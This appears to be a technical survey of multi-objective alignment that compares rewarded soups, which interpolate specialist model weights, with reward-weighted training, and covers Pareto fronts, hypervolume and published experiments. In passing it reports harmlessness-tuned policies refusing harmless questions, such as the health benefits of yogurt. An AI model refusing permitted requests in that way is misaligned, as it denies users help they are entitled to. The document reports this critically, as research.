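# Rewarded soups and reward weighting in multi-objective alignment: why interpolating policy weights covers only part of the trade-offs

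## Several rewards, one model: the background

Multi-objective alignment is the training of a model towards several goals at once, such as useful, harmless and amusing answers, when the goals partly conflict and users differ over how much each should count. Rewarded soups are one of the methods that require the least computing. Developers fine-tune one copy of a language model on each goal, then average the copies' parameters in proportions they can change for each user. The main competing method, reward weighting, needs a separate training run for every mix of goals. Soups avoid these extra runs, but their compromises are often worse when the goals conflict. Measuring and explaining this difference requires a way to compare whole collections of models, each of which balances the goals differently.

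### Fine-tuning on a single reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a distribution over responses y for each prompt x, and in this role it is called a policy, written π(y | x).

Developers usually build such a policy in three stages: pre-training on large amounts of text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and optimisation of a reward (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarded soups*). The last stage needs a number that measures how good a response is. What users want is rarely available as a number, so developers train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, for example, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) took their helpfulness and harmlessness scores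 from two small language models that other researchers had trained on human judgements of answers. Each model takes a question and an answer and returns one number.

Training then runs in rounds. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that responses which scored better than expected become more likely. Left to itself this loop can drift towards strange text that happens to score well, because a proxy reward is a poor guide far from the kind of text it came from. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the initial model π₀, the one they had before this stage. The quantity they maximise is

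E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E[R] is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues used β = 0.2, so a response that is ten times as likely as under the initial model is penalized by 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46 reward points. The penalty applies only to probabilities, so it does not directly limit how far the parameters move.

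If a policy could take any form at all, the best one would have an exact formula, which Lee and colleagues give:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is the initial model tilted towards high reward, and a real network only approximates it.

Suppose someone asks a model which animals they can hunt for fun, and it has three possible responses: a refusal, a cautious answer and a full answer. The initial model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a helpfulness reward scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula tilts the probabilities to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Average helpfulness rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and the KL divergence from the initial model is 0.32. With β = 0.2, the full answer gets 99% of the probability, and the other two share the remaining 1%.

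### Why one reward is not enough

Now suppose that a harmlessness reward scores the same three responses in reverse, giving 2 to the refusal, 1 to the cautious answer and 0 to the full one. A policy trained on this reward alone, again with β = 1, refuses 78% of the time. Its average harmlessness rises from 1.30 to 1.74, and its average helpfulness falls from 0.70 to 0.26. The policy trained only on helpfulness has its average harmlessness drop to 0.65. Both policies are specialists, meaning policies fine-tuned on one reward from the shared initial model. Conflict is the degree to which training on one reward lowers another.

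In this toy case the two scores always sum to 2, so every gain on one is an equal loss on the other, and no compromise is better than any other. Real rewards seldom conflict so completely. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) shows three responses to a request for help with hacking a computer network, each scored for helpfulness and safety, in that order. When only helpfulness counted, the response gave operational advice and scored (0.91, 0.18). When only safety counted, it was a bare refusal and scored (0.30, 0.79). With equal weights, the response declined but pointed to legitimate resources on network security, and scored (0.65, 0.74). Its scores total 1.39, compared with 1.09 for each of the other two. Compromises like this one make the subject worth studying, and a method that produces only the extremes misses them.

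Lee and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of goals conflict. They took responses from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, scored each with two reward models, and counted how often the two ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree on half the pairs. Harmlessness and helpfulness scores agreed on 26%, both on HH-RLHF (a collection of conversations with human preference labels) and on BeaverTails (a set of questions chosen for their safety risks), with rank correlations of about −0.65. Humour and helpfulness scores agreed on 36% to 38%. For summaries of Reddit posts, quality and faithfulness scores agreed on about 44%, close to chance, and for such nearly unrelated pairs of goals there was little trade-off for any method to trace. *EvoPref* (2026), which searches for varied policies with an evolutionary algorithm, reports a similar correlation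 of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness, while honesty correlated only weakly with either.

These figures depend on particular reward models and prompts, though, and do not measure helpfulness and harmlessness as such. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of scorer matters. They trained two specialists from the open model Llama-3.1-8B. On the proxy rewards, one scored 1.91 for helpfulness and −1.23 for harmlessness, and the other scored −0.35 and 1.12, which looks like severe conflict between the two goals. (The row labels in their results appear to be swapped, but the pattern is the same either way.) They also had a large language model grade the answers from 0 to 10. On that scale the specialists still differed in helpfulness, 5.79 against 3.57, but hardly at all in harmlessness, 8.47 against 8.71.

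Lee and colleagues found a fault of this kind in one of their own training rewards. Policies weighted mostly toward harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward scored those refusals highly, but a different harmlessness model, not used in training, scored them badly. So part of the conflict measured on HH-RLHF comes from rewarding needless refusals. They consider BeaverTails cleaner, since refusing is the right response to a truly harmful question. But in their own BeaverTails example, the question about hunting for fun, the policy listed deer, ducks and elk when only helpfulness counted, added advice about licences and local law at equal weights, and refused outright when only harmlessness counted, which seems to help no one.

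*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) traces the conflict between rewards to prompts that limit which combinations of rewards a response can reach, and proposes rewriting those prompts to invite answers that score well on more than one reward. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that when objectives conflict, training on a weighted loss may also fail to find an update that improves all of them.

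### Dominance and the Pareto front

We can compare policies by first reducing each one to a short list of numbers. *VC-Soup* (2026), a paper on merging models for several values, defines a policy's performance on a value as its expected reward, which is the reward averaged over prompts and the policy's responses to them. If the two rewards are helpfulness and harmlessness, each policy is a point on a plot with average helpfulness on the horizontal axis and average harmlessness on the vertical axis. Here are five invented policies.

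| Point | Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpfulness specialist | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Even compromise | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Poor compromise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Cautious compromise | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Harmlessness specialist | 0.20 | 0.90 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. Point 2 dominates point 3 because it scores 0.70 on both rewards and point 3 scores 0.50, so nobody who cares about these two rewards has a reason to choose point 3. Neither point 2 nor point 4 dominates the other, because each is better on one reward. The Pareto front consists of the reward combinations that no available policy dominates. If these five policies were the only ones available, the front would be points 1, 2, 4 and 5, running from the lower right of the plot to the upper left, with point 3 inside it.

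The best point on the front depends on the user's preferences, which the field expresses as preference weights μ. These are non-negative numbers, one per reward, that sum to 1. A user who cares equally about both rewards has μ = (0.5, 0.5) and values a policy at half its helpfulness plus half its harmlessness. For this user, point 2 scores 0.70 and either specialist scores 0.55. A more cautious user with μ = (0.25, 0.75) does best with point 4, which scores about 0.74, just ahead of the harmlessness specialist at about 0.73. With μ = (1, 0), only helpfulness counts, so point 1 is best.

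Published fronts are often narrower than this one. In *EvoPref*, policies at one end scored above 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness, while policies at the other end scored above 0.95 on harmlessness and 0.72 on helpfulness. Neither end scored very low on the other reward, so the choice of policy matters less than the word "conflict" may suggest.

### Hypervolume, and what it can hide

A method such as rewarded soups produces many policies, which researchers often summarize with a single number. The most common is hypervolume, the size of the region of reward space that the policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With two rewards, it is the total area covered by the rectangles between the reference point and each policy's rewards, with overlaps counted once.

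With the reference point at (0, 0), the region dominated by points 1, 2 and 5 splits into three vertical strips. From helpfulness 0 to 0.20, the harmlessness specialist sets the height, so the area is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. From 0.20 to 0.70, the even compromise sets the height, so the area is 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. From 0.70 to 0.90, the helpfulness specialist sets the height, so the area is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The hypervolume is the sum of these areas, 0.57. Adding point 4 would raise it to 0.60, and adding the dominated point 3 would change nothing.

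Suppose a second method produces strong specialists at (1.00, 0.35) and (0.35, 1.00) but a weak compromise at (0.45, 0.45). The strips come to 0.35, 0.045 and 0.1925, for a total of 0.5875, so the second method has the higher hypervolume. It would still be higher without the compromise, at 0.5775. Yet a user who wants at least 0.5 on both rewards can't use any of its policies, while the first method has one at 0.70 on both. Strong specialists can therefore give a method a high hypervolume even when its compromise is weak. This matters for soups because a soup's endpoints are the specialists themselves, so interpolation has to be judged by the policies between them.

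The choice of reference point can also determine which method scores higher. With the point at (0.2, 0.2) instead of (0, 0), the first method scores 0.25 and the second 0.2275. Reference points differ between papers. Kong and colleagues use −0.1 on every reward, whereas Lee and colleagues take the worst score that any compared method obtained on each reward and subtract a tenth of the range. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable, and small differences within a paper deserve some suspicion. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better in their results.

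### Three demands on a set of policies

A set of policies serves a user well when each policy is undominated, the policies together span the front from end to end without large gaps, and the user can find the policy that fits their stated preference. Coverage is how close the set comes to the whole front.

Hypervolume combines the quality of the policies with their variety, so Tan and colleagues add other measures. One is the average distance from the points of a reference front to the nearest policy in the set, which increases if the set has a gap in the middle. Another, maximum spread, uses the range between the best and worst scores on each reward, so it would not change if every compromise were removed. To check how well the results match a user's preferences, they compute the cosine of the angle between the preference weights and the rewards obtained. This is a weak test on its own,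 because for a user with equal weights the poor compromise at (0.50, 0.50) gets a perfect score even though the policy at (0.70, 0.70) dominates it.

*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the mean inner product, which scores each policy using the preference weights it was requested for and averages the scores over many such weights. Lee and colleagues report this too, along with the score at the preference each method serves worst. The invented methods above show why the worst case is informative. Suppose three users ask for pure helpfulness, an even balance and pure harmlessness, and each gets the policy meant for them. The averages are close, at 0.83 for the first method and 0.82 for the second, but the worst-served user gets 0.70 from the first and only 0.45 from the second. In the second method, that is the user who wanted an even balance, and they would have been better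 off with one of the method's specialists, which is worth 0.675 at equal weights.

A subtler failure in finding the right policy is that changing a reward's weight can move the scores in the wrong direction. Xie and colleagues give an example from PARM, an earlier method that steers a frozen model with a single adjustable reward model. On a sample prompt, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 1.0 to 0.9 raised the helpfulness score and lowered the harmlessness score, the opposite of what a user would intend. This is one prompt, so it is only an illustration.

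### No one knows the true front

All of this requires a front to measure against, and nobody has one for a large language model because there are far too many possible parameter settings to search. Rame and colleagues add that a better initial model, more data or a different learning algorithm could improve every reward at once, so a front only makes sense relative to a training procedure. They therefore compared their soups with reward-weighted runs and kept everything else the same. Tan and colleagues pool the policies from all the methods they tested and use the undominated ones as their reference, so adding a new method can change the other methods' distances to it.

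Soups are judged against the best front that some other method has found. Kong and colleagues describe reward-weighted training as an upper bound, but on two of their three tasks it did not beat their own method on average weighted reward. Lee and colleagues also report that a single model they trained matched or exceeded it on conversation tasks. Reward-weighted training is therefore a strong reference, but not a true upper bound. A soup that falls short of it has certainly missed something achievable, but even one that matches it may be well below the best possible front.

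The reward scores on the axes are also proxies, and Kong and colleagues warn against treating gains in them as gains in true alignment. Lee and colleagues re-scored existing responses with reward models that had not been used in training, and their own method kept its lead. In the same test, Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a model to follow target scores written into the prompt, had a front far inside those of the other methods.

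## Rewarded soups: the recipe, its two hypotheses and the first results

Reward weighting trains a policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, with a new run for each choice of the preference weights μ. With two rewards and weights spaced 0.1 apart, that takes 11 runs. The same spacing takes 66 runs with three rewards and 1,001 with five. Rame and colleagues presented rewarded soups at NeurIPS in 2023. Their method needs only one run per reward because it leaves the choice of trade-off until after training.

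### The recipe

1. Take one pre-trained model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Every specialist starts from this model.
2. Fine-tune one copy on each reward, with the same algorithm and settings each time. The runs don't need to communicate, so they can go ahead in parallel on separate machines.
3. Average the specialists' parameters with merging coefficients λ, which gives the soup θ_λ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N.
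4. Try many values of λ, let each soup answer a set of validation prompts, score the answers with the user's own reward, and keep the best soup.

If a parameter is 0.40 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.60 in the harmlessness specialist, the soup with λ = (0.75, 0.25) sets it to 0.45, and the same rule applies to every other parameter. The soup is a single network the same size as one specialist, so running it takes no more compute. Adding a reward later requires training one new specialist, without retraining the others.

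The search in the fourth step involves no training, but each candidate soup has to generate answers. A fine grid over λ grows with the number of rewards just as a grid over μ does, although each point requires an evaluation instead of a training run. Many users of the method skip the search and set λ equal to μ, but this shortcut has its own problems.

It is not obvious that averaging should work at all. A neural network is a nonlinear function of its parameters, so the average of two good settings could easily produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues rely on the specialists staying close to each other, which the shared starting point encourages. Write f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x, and take two specialists with θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. Close to θ_λ the output is roughly linear in the parameters. Let g be the gradient of the output at θ_λ multiplied by θ₁ − θ₂. Moving from θ_λ to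 θ₁ then changes the output by about λg, and moving to θ₂ changes it by about −(1 − λ)g. When we average the two specialists' outputs with weights 1 − λ and λ, these changes cancel, which leaves

f(x, θ_λ) ≈ (1 − λ)·f(x, θ₁) + λ·f(x, θ₂).

The error grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. A soup of two close specialists therefore behaves much like running both and averaging their outputs, but uses half the compute. In a test on image captions, averaging the outputs did somewhat better than averaging the parameters, as one would expect if the soup approximates output averaging.

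### How they differ from model soups

The name comes from an earlier method with a different purpose. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on the same classification task, varying settings such as the learning rate. The best single model classified 80.38% of the test images correctly. Averaging the weights of all 72 models equally gave 79.97%. A "greedy soup", which adds models to the average one at a time, best first, and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall, reached 81.03%. The gain was larger on five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of images, where mean accuracy was 47.83% for the best single model and 50.75% for the greedy soup.

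All 72 models had the same goal, and the aim was to produce one better model. In a rewarded soup, the settings stay fixed while the rewards differ, and the aim is a range of models from which users choose. Rame and colleagues tested whether the older method could provide that range. For each reward, they trained two caption models with different random seeds and averaged their weights in various proportions. These averages covered only a small part of the front. They also combined the two methods by first averaging the pair for each reward and then interpolating between the two averages, which kept the benefits of both.

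### Two hypotheses of very different strength

Rame and colleagues rest the method on two statements that they call working hypotheses, since they had experimental support for them but no general proof. Hypothesis 1 is linear mode connectivity, extended to several rewards. For every choice of merging coefficients and every reward R_k,

R_k(Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢR_k(θᵢ).

So on each reward, the soup scores at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores. Earlier work defined connectivity for a single measure, such as accuracy, but here the inequality has to hold for all the rewards at once, including those on which some specialists do badly.

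The two specialists in the invented example above score (0.90, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.90) on helpfulness and harmlessness. Under Hypothesis 1, a soup with equal coefficients must score at least 0.55 on both rewards. A soup with three quarters of the weight on the helpfulness specialist must score at least 0.725 on helpfulness and 0.375 on harmlessness.

This is a low bar, because a developer could reach it without merging anything, by keeping both specialists and tossing a weighted coin for each prompt to decide which one answers. The average rewards would be exactly the weighted averages on the right-hand side. Under Hypothesis 1, averaging parameters therefore does no worse than the coin toss. That is worth knowing about a nonlinear network, and merging saves storing and serving several models, but the hypothesis doesn't guarantee good compromises.

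Hypothesis 2 is that the soups form a Pareto coverage set, a set of policies that contains at least one policy for every reward combination on the Pareto front. Here the front is defined over all parameter settings that training could reach. Suppose the equal soup in the example scores (0.56, 0.56). Hypothesis 1 holds at that point, with 0.01 to spare on each reward. But the example also had a policy at (0.70, 0.70), which dominates the soup. If training could reach that policy and no soup matches it, Hypothesis 2 is false.

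The two hypotheses also require different evidence. Testing the first requires only the specialists and some of their soups. The second is a claim about every model that training could have produced, so no experiment can confirm it, but a single policy that dominates the soups would refute it. Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately, but their proof assumes that the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters with similar curvatures.

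### What Lemma 1 proves

Suppose a user values a policy by a weighted sum of the proxy rewards, R̂ = Σᵢ μᵢRᵢ. If Hypothesis 2 holds, then some soup is optimal for this user (Lemma 1).

To prove this, let θ be the policy that maximises R̂ among all attainable policies. No other policy dominates θ, because a policy that was better on one reward and no worse on the rest would have a higher weighted sum. If some weight is zero, the two sums can tie, so we choose θ to be an undominated policy among those tied for best. So θ is on the Pareto front. By Hypothesis 2, some soup gets the same rewards as θ, and therefore the same R̂.

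Every step of the proof before the last holds for any set of policies, not just soups. The last step applies the result to soups by assuming Hypothesis 2. The lemma therefore restates what Hypothesis 2 would mean for a user and gives no independent reason to believe that soups are optimal. Hypothesis 1 cannot replace Hypothesis 2 in the proof. In the example, a user with equal preference weights would get 0.56 from the soup, barely more than the 0.55 from either specialist, even though a policy worth 0.70 exists.

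The argument would work for any user who always prefers a dominating policy, even if their preferences do not form a weighted sum. This suggests that Hypothesis 2 is a strong assumption. The lemma does not give the value of λ, which the user still has to find, and it does not account for anything the user cares about that the proxy rewards do not measure.

### The first experiments

Rame and colleagues tested soups on language, image and simulated walking tasks. For each task, they kept the default architecture, settings and algorithm and changed only the reward. For Hypothesis 1, they checked whether the soups' rewards lay above the straight line between the specialists' rewards, and they report that this held throughout. For Hypothesis 2, they trained the reward-weighted reference for several values of μ in some tasks but, to save compute, only for μ = 0.5 in others. In the table, smaller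 areas are better.

| Task | Rewards | Soups compared with reward weighting |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Behind: area 0.367 against 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | About level: 1.176 against 1.186 |
| Technical answers, film reviews, assistant | Two general judges of answers | Front passes through the μ = 0.5 run |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | Level: 0.140 for both |
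| Image captions | BLEU4, ROUGE | Clearly ahead |
| Image captions | BLEU1, METEOR | Behind |
| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores | Ahead |
| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores, nsfw score | Behind |
| Walking | Speed, speed with an effort penalty | Slightly behind the μ = 0.5 run |

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning on a set of instructions. The model was then trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added beside the frozen original ones. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. In one example, the task was to summarise a news story about vigilantes in Malawi hunting suspected vampires. The completeness specialist mentioned the killings, the United Nations, the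 American embassy and the no-go zones, while the faithfulness specialist wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death". As λ shifted weight from the first specialist to the second, the soups gradually dropped details, but their sentences stayed grammatical.

On news summaries, the area for soups is 8% larger than for reward weighting, a modest but visible shortfall. On Reddit posts it is less than 1% smaller, too small a difference to rank the methods without repeated runs. The two tasks' areas are on different scales, so 1.176 and 0.367 can't be compared directly. These are the only language tasks for which Rame and colleagues compared whole fronts.

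In the other language tasks, including the assistant task, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Such models should agree about most answers, so there was little conflict for a soup to resolve. The assistant task took its prompts from HH-RLHF, the data on which Lee and colleagues later found helpfulness and harmlessness scores strongly opposed, but none of its reward models was a dedicated harmlessness score. The original experiments therefore never tested soups on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, for which the field now mostly uses them. The reference was also a single run at μ = 0.5, so a front that passes through that point might still fall short elsewhere.

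For captions, the rewards were formulas that compare a caption with several written by people. BLEU1 measures how many of the caption's words appear in the human ones, and BLEU4 does the same for runs of four words. ROUGE measures how much of the human captions the new one recovers, and METEOR also counts synonyms as matches. Training on BLEU1 alone lowered ROUGE somewhat. Soups of the BLEU1 and ROUGE specialists produced a front with the same area as reward weighting, 0.140. The initial model had already been optimised for a fifth metric, CIDEr. An equal average of this model and four other specialists beat it on every metric except CIDEr. The soups still performed well when Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training for captions and for news summaries.

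The paper's captioning experiments also include a counterexample to the strict form of Hypothesis 2. Interpolating between the policy trained with reward weighting at μ = 0.5 and each of the BLEU1 and ROUGE specialists gave a better front than the plain soups did. So some attainable policies were better than any plain soup, even for the pair of rewards on which the two methods' areas were equal. The paper acknowledges this as a limit of the hypothesis and suggests that a developer who can do more training runs than there are rewards could train a few reward-weighted policies as extra ingredients for the soup.

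The image generator was a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters. The two rewards were aesthetic scores, one based on a large collection of rated photographs and the other on a mix of real-life and manga images. For each reward, Rame and colleagues generated 10,000 images, discarded the lower-scoring half, and fine-tuned a tenth of the parameters on the rest, giving more weight to images that scored higher. Soups of the two resulting specialists beat reward weighting. Moving a tenth or a fifth of the way from the photograph specialist to the other specialist even raised the photograph score. If the photograph specialist had maximised its own reward, no soup could have scored higher on it, so part of the soups' advantage comes from imperfect training of the specialists.

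Two further tasks add less to these results. In visual question answering, the soups again traced a front between two word-matching rewards. In visual grounding, where the model draws a box around the object a phrase describes, each specialist concentrated on small, medium or large objects. An equal average of all three performed about as well as the initial model, and so did reward weighting. Soups let a user favour one size over another, but a user who cared equally about all sizes gained little or nothing from the three training runs.

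In the walking task, a simulated humanoid earned a reward equal to its speed minus α times the sum of its squared actions, which penalises effort. The risky specialist was trained with α = 0 and the cautious one with α = 1. Averaging the two rewards gives the same formula with α = 0.5, so equal reward weighting here means training with half the cautious specialist's penalty. That single run did slightly better than the soups' front.

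Rame and colleagues also estimated how many reward-weighted runs it takes to match soups. They imagined users whose preferences between two rewards were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and gave each user the best available policy. On average, two specialists and their soups served these users better than a small number of reward-weighted runs, which matched them only as the number of runs grew. The comparison slightly favors soups because it averages over all possible choices of μ for the reward-weighted runs, including badly spaced ones that a sensible developer would avoid. Soups do save training runs, but this saving is separate from the quality of their compromises.

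### Rewards that pull apart

In an appendix, Rame and colleagues conclude that soups gain most when the rewards are similar. The captioning results fit this pattern. Soups were clearly ahead with BLEU4 and ROUGE, while the two methods tied with BLEU1 and ROUGE, which are less similar. Soups lost when the second reward was METEOR, the outlier, since training on it made the other metrics worse.

In image generation, the soups again beat reward weighting when the rewards were two aesthetic scores. Rame and colleagues then added a third reward, an NSFW detector that estimates how likely an image is to be safe. This score tended to fall as image quality rose, because the detector flagged poor images less often. With all three rewards, reward weighting scored higher than the soup.

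This evidence is limited because it rests on three pairs of caption metrics and two sets of image rewards, and because Rame and colleagues judged similarity only after seeing the results, from how training on one reward affected the others. But the pattern is plausible, and it weakens the main argument for the method, since users most need a choice of trade-offs when the rewards conflict. Rame and colleagues accept that soups will probably do worse when rewards are fully opposed. Such rewards may push the specialists so far apart that connectivity breaks, or the rewards may curve differently around the specialists, which loosens their theoretical guarantee. For the nsfw case, they propose first training a model on all the rewards together, then starting every specialist from that model.

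### Why soups sometimes beat reward weighting

Soups beat reward weighting on two aesthetic scores and on BLEU4 with ROUGE, though they should at best have tied if they only approximated it. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging both trades one reward against another and reduces the effect of random differences between training runs, such as the order of the data. Ordinary model soups benefit from the second effect, which would help even if all the specialists had the same reward.

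They present this as speculation, though the image result fits it. A specialist that scores higher on its own reward after being mixed with another has probably picked up some noise. If they are right, part of the soups' success is unrelated to trade-offs. The comparison is also uneven, because each soup averages at least two training runs while each reward-weighted policy comes from one. Averaging two reward-weighted runs with the same μ would give both methods the benefit, and the case for soups would be stronger if they still won.

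### Personalized Soups

A few months after the first paper, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to conflicting styles of answer in *Personalized Soups* and had people judge the results. They defined three dimensions with two opposite preferences each. An answer could suit a schoolchild or a doctoral student, be concise or thorough, and be friendly or unfriendly. They trained the reward models on GPT-4's comparisons of pairs of answers for each preference, then trained one policy per preference from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned model. Choosing one preference per dimension gives eight kinds of simulated user, and for each user they merged the three matching policies out of the six.

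The main baseline, Prompted-MORL, was a single policy trained on all eight combinations of preferences. The preferences were written into the prompt, and the training signal was the average of the three rewards. Each new dimension doubles the number of combinations but adds only two specialists, so ten dimensions would mean 1,024 combinations and 20 specialists.

With GPT-4 as the judge, Personalized Soups had the highest average win rate against the other methods, 55.2% compared with 52.5% for Prompted-MORL. It also won 53.0% of its direct comparisons with Prompted-MORL, excluding ties. With 24 crowdworkers as judges, Prompted-MORL came first with an average of 58.7%. Personalized Soups came second with 55.3%, still ahead of ordinary training on general preferences and of prompting alone, but it won only 43.8% of its direct comparisons with Prompted-MORL. The human result deserves more weight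 because GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels.

Jang and colleagues then added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16, but for the soups they trained only the two new specialists. The soups won 59.1% of the comparisons, again with GPT-4 as judge.

The preferences conflict only within a dimension, and no user asked for both ends of the same dimension. The soups therefore combined, for example, a concise policy with a friendly one, but never with a thorough one. The results are good evidence that separately trained styles can be combined, but they don't show how well soups compromise between opposed goals.

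### Later results with compatible goals

The method soon became a standard baseline. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it easy to implement and widely used, but criticizes it for ignoring the effect of competing objectives during training. Kong and colleagues still train their specialists as rewarded soups does, and change only how the specialists are combined.

The clearest recent success is in programming. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate policies on rewards of increasing strictness, from accepting any program that passed the tests with small inputs to requiring it to pass every test. On hard problems, the policies trained on loose rewards wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while those trained on strict rewards wrote more programs with wrong answers. Interpolating between one loose and one strict policy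 reproduced this trade-off, which otherwise took a series of training runs, in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Extrapolating somewhat beyond either policy continued the trade-off, with the share of solved problems nearly unchanged.

These results show that simple interpolation still works on models much larger than LLaMA-7B. But the rewards were nested, meaning any program that satisfies the strict reward also satisfies the loose one, so a single answer could always earn both. That isn't true when one reward favors answering a request and another favors refusing it.

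Merging also does well when the specialists learn separate tasks. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares merged specialists with one jointly trained policy on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and finds no statistically significant difference on the main measure. The specialists' parameter changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so they cancelled little of each other when merged. However, the noise could hide a difference of one or two tasks.

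Developers who combine skills in this way don't always use a plain average. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open model family, merges specialists for skills such as search and tool use with a method that corrects for overlap between their changes. Its coefficients keep each specialist's own change at about full strength, whereas an equal soup of two specialists halves each change.

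## Weighting the rewards: what the trained baseline can reach

Reward weighting trains a model directly for each compromise. It needs one run per μ, and adding a reward means repeating every run. The wider multi-objective literature calls this method linear scalarisation. Researchers judge soups against these runs, so the comparison depends on which parts of the Pareto front the runs can reach. The parts they miss may also help explain where soups fall short.

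### A line pushed against the attainable rewards

On a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Equal weights give a line that falls at 45 degrees, and more weight on helpfulness makes it steeper. Maximising the weighted sum means moving this line up and to the right as far as possible while it still touches the set of attainable rewards. The target of training is the policy at the point of contact.

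Four of the invented policies from earlier each have the highest weighted sum over a different range of weights: the helpfulness specialist at (0.90, 0.20), the even compromise at (0.70, 0.70), the cautious compromise at (0.40, 0.85) and the harmlessness specialist at (0.20, 0.90).

| Policy | Weights on helpfulness for which it wins |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness specialist | Below 0.20 |
| Cautious compromise | 0.20 to 0.33 |
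| Even compromise | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| Helpfulness specialist | Above 0.71 |

Eleven runs with weights spaced 0.1 apart would produce only these four policies, so most would duplicate another run. Three runs with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 would miss the cautious compromise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) raises this as a general problem, since there are infinitely many weights and it is not obvious that a finite number of runs will find every policy worth having.

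When every weight is positive, the policy at the point of contact is Pareto-optimal. As in the proof of Lemma 1, any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum, but no policy has one.

If one reward has zero weight, the trained policy can be a dominated one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one action scores (0.8, 0.2) and another (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first reward, the two actions tie, so training could end with the dominated one. The proof needs only a small adjustment to cover the KL penalty. Because the weights sum to 1, subtracting β·KL from the weighted sum is the same as subtracting it from every reward, so the proof holds for the penalised rewards. The proof also assumes that training finds the true maximum, which a real run may not do.

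### An undominated policy that no weights select

The converse does not hold. A policy can be Pareto-optimal without maximising any weighted sum.

Suppose that the only policies available are the two specialists, at (0.90, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.90), and a compromise at (0.50, 0.50). Neither specialist dominates the compromise, so all three are on the front. The compromise has a weighted sum of 0.50 for every μ. If w is the weight on helpfulness, the specialists have sums of 0.20 + 0.70w and 0.90 − 0.70w. Both equal 0.55 at w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of them is higher. The compromise lies below the straight line between the specialists, so no choice of μ gives it the highest weighted sum.

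An appendix to *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, by Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), has a similar example. The paper is about fair decisions in areas such as insurance and admissions. The example scores three policies on unfair actions and unfair outcomes, where lower is better. The printed scores are (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5), so no policy dominates another. The middle policy beats the first only if the weight on unfair actions is below 0.09, and beats the third only if that weight is above 0.21. No weight satisfies both conditions, so linear scalarisation finds only the outer two. The geometry is correct for the printed scores, but they don't match the data model in the same appendix, which gives the third policy an outcome score of 0.9 instead of 0.5. With that score, the first policy would dominate the third, and linear scalarisation could find the middle one.

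When a method misses such a point, users whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards lose nothing, because one of the specialists is worth at least 0.55 to them and the compromise only 0.50. The users who lose are those with other kinds of preference, such as someone who needs at least 0.4 on both rewards. The survey gives the example of a mine owner who can dig for one mineral, for another, or at a poorer site that has both. The owner may choose the mixed site to keep two groups of clients partly satisfied, even if no set of prices makes it the most valuable.

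### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation can select points in a dent. It starts from an ideal point z, made up of the best attainable score on each reward (usually plus a small margin), and looks for the policy that minimises

max over i of μᵢ(zᵢ − Rᵢ).

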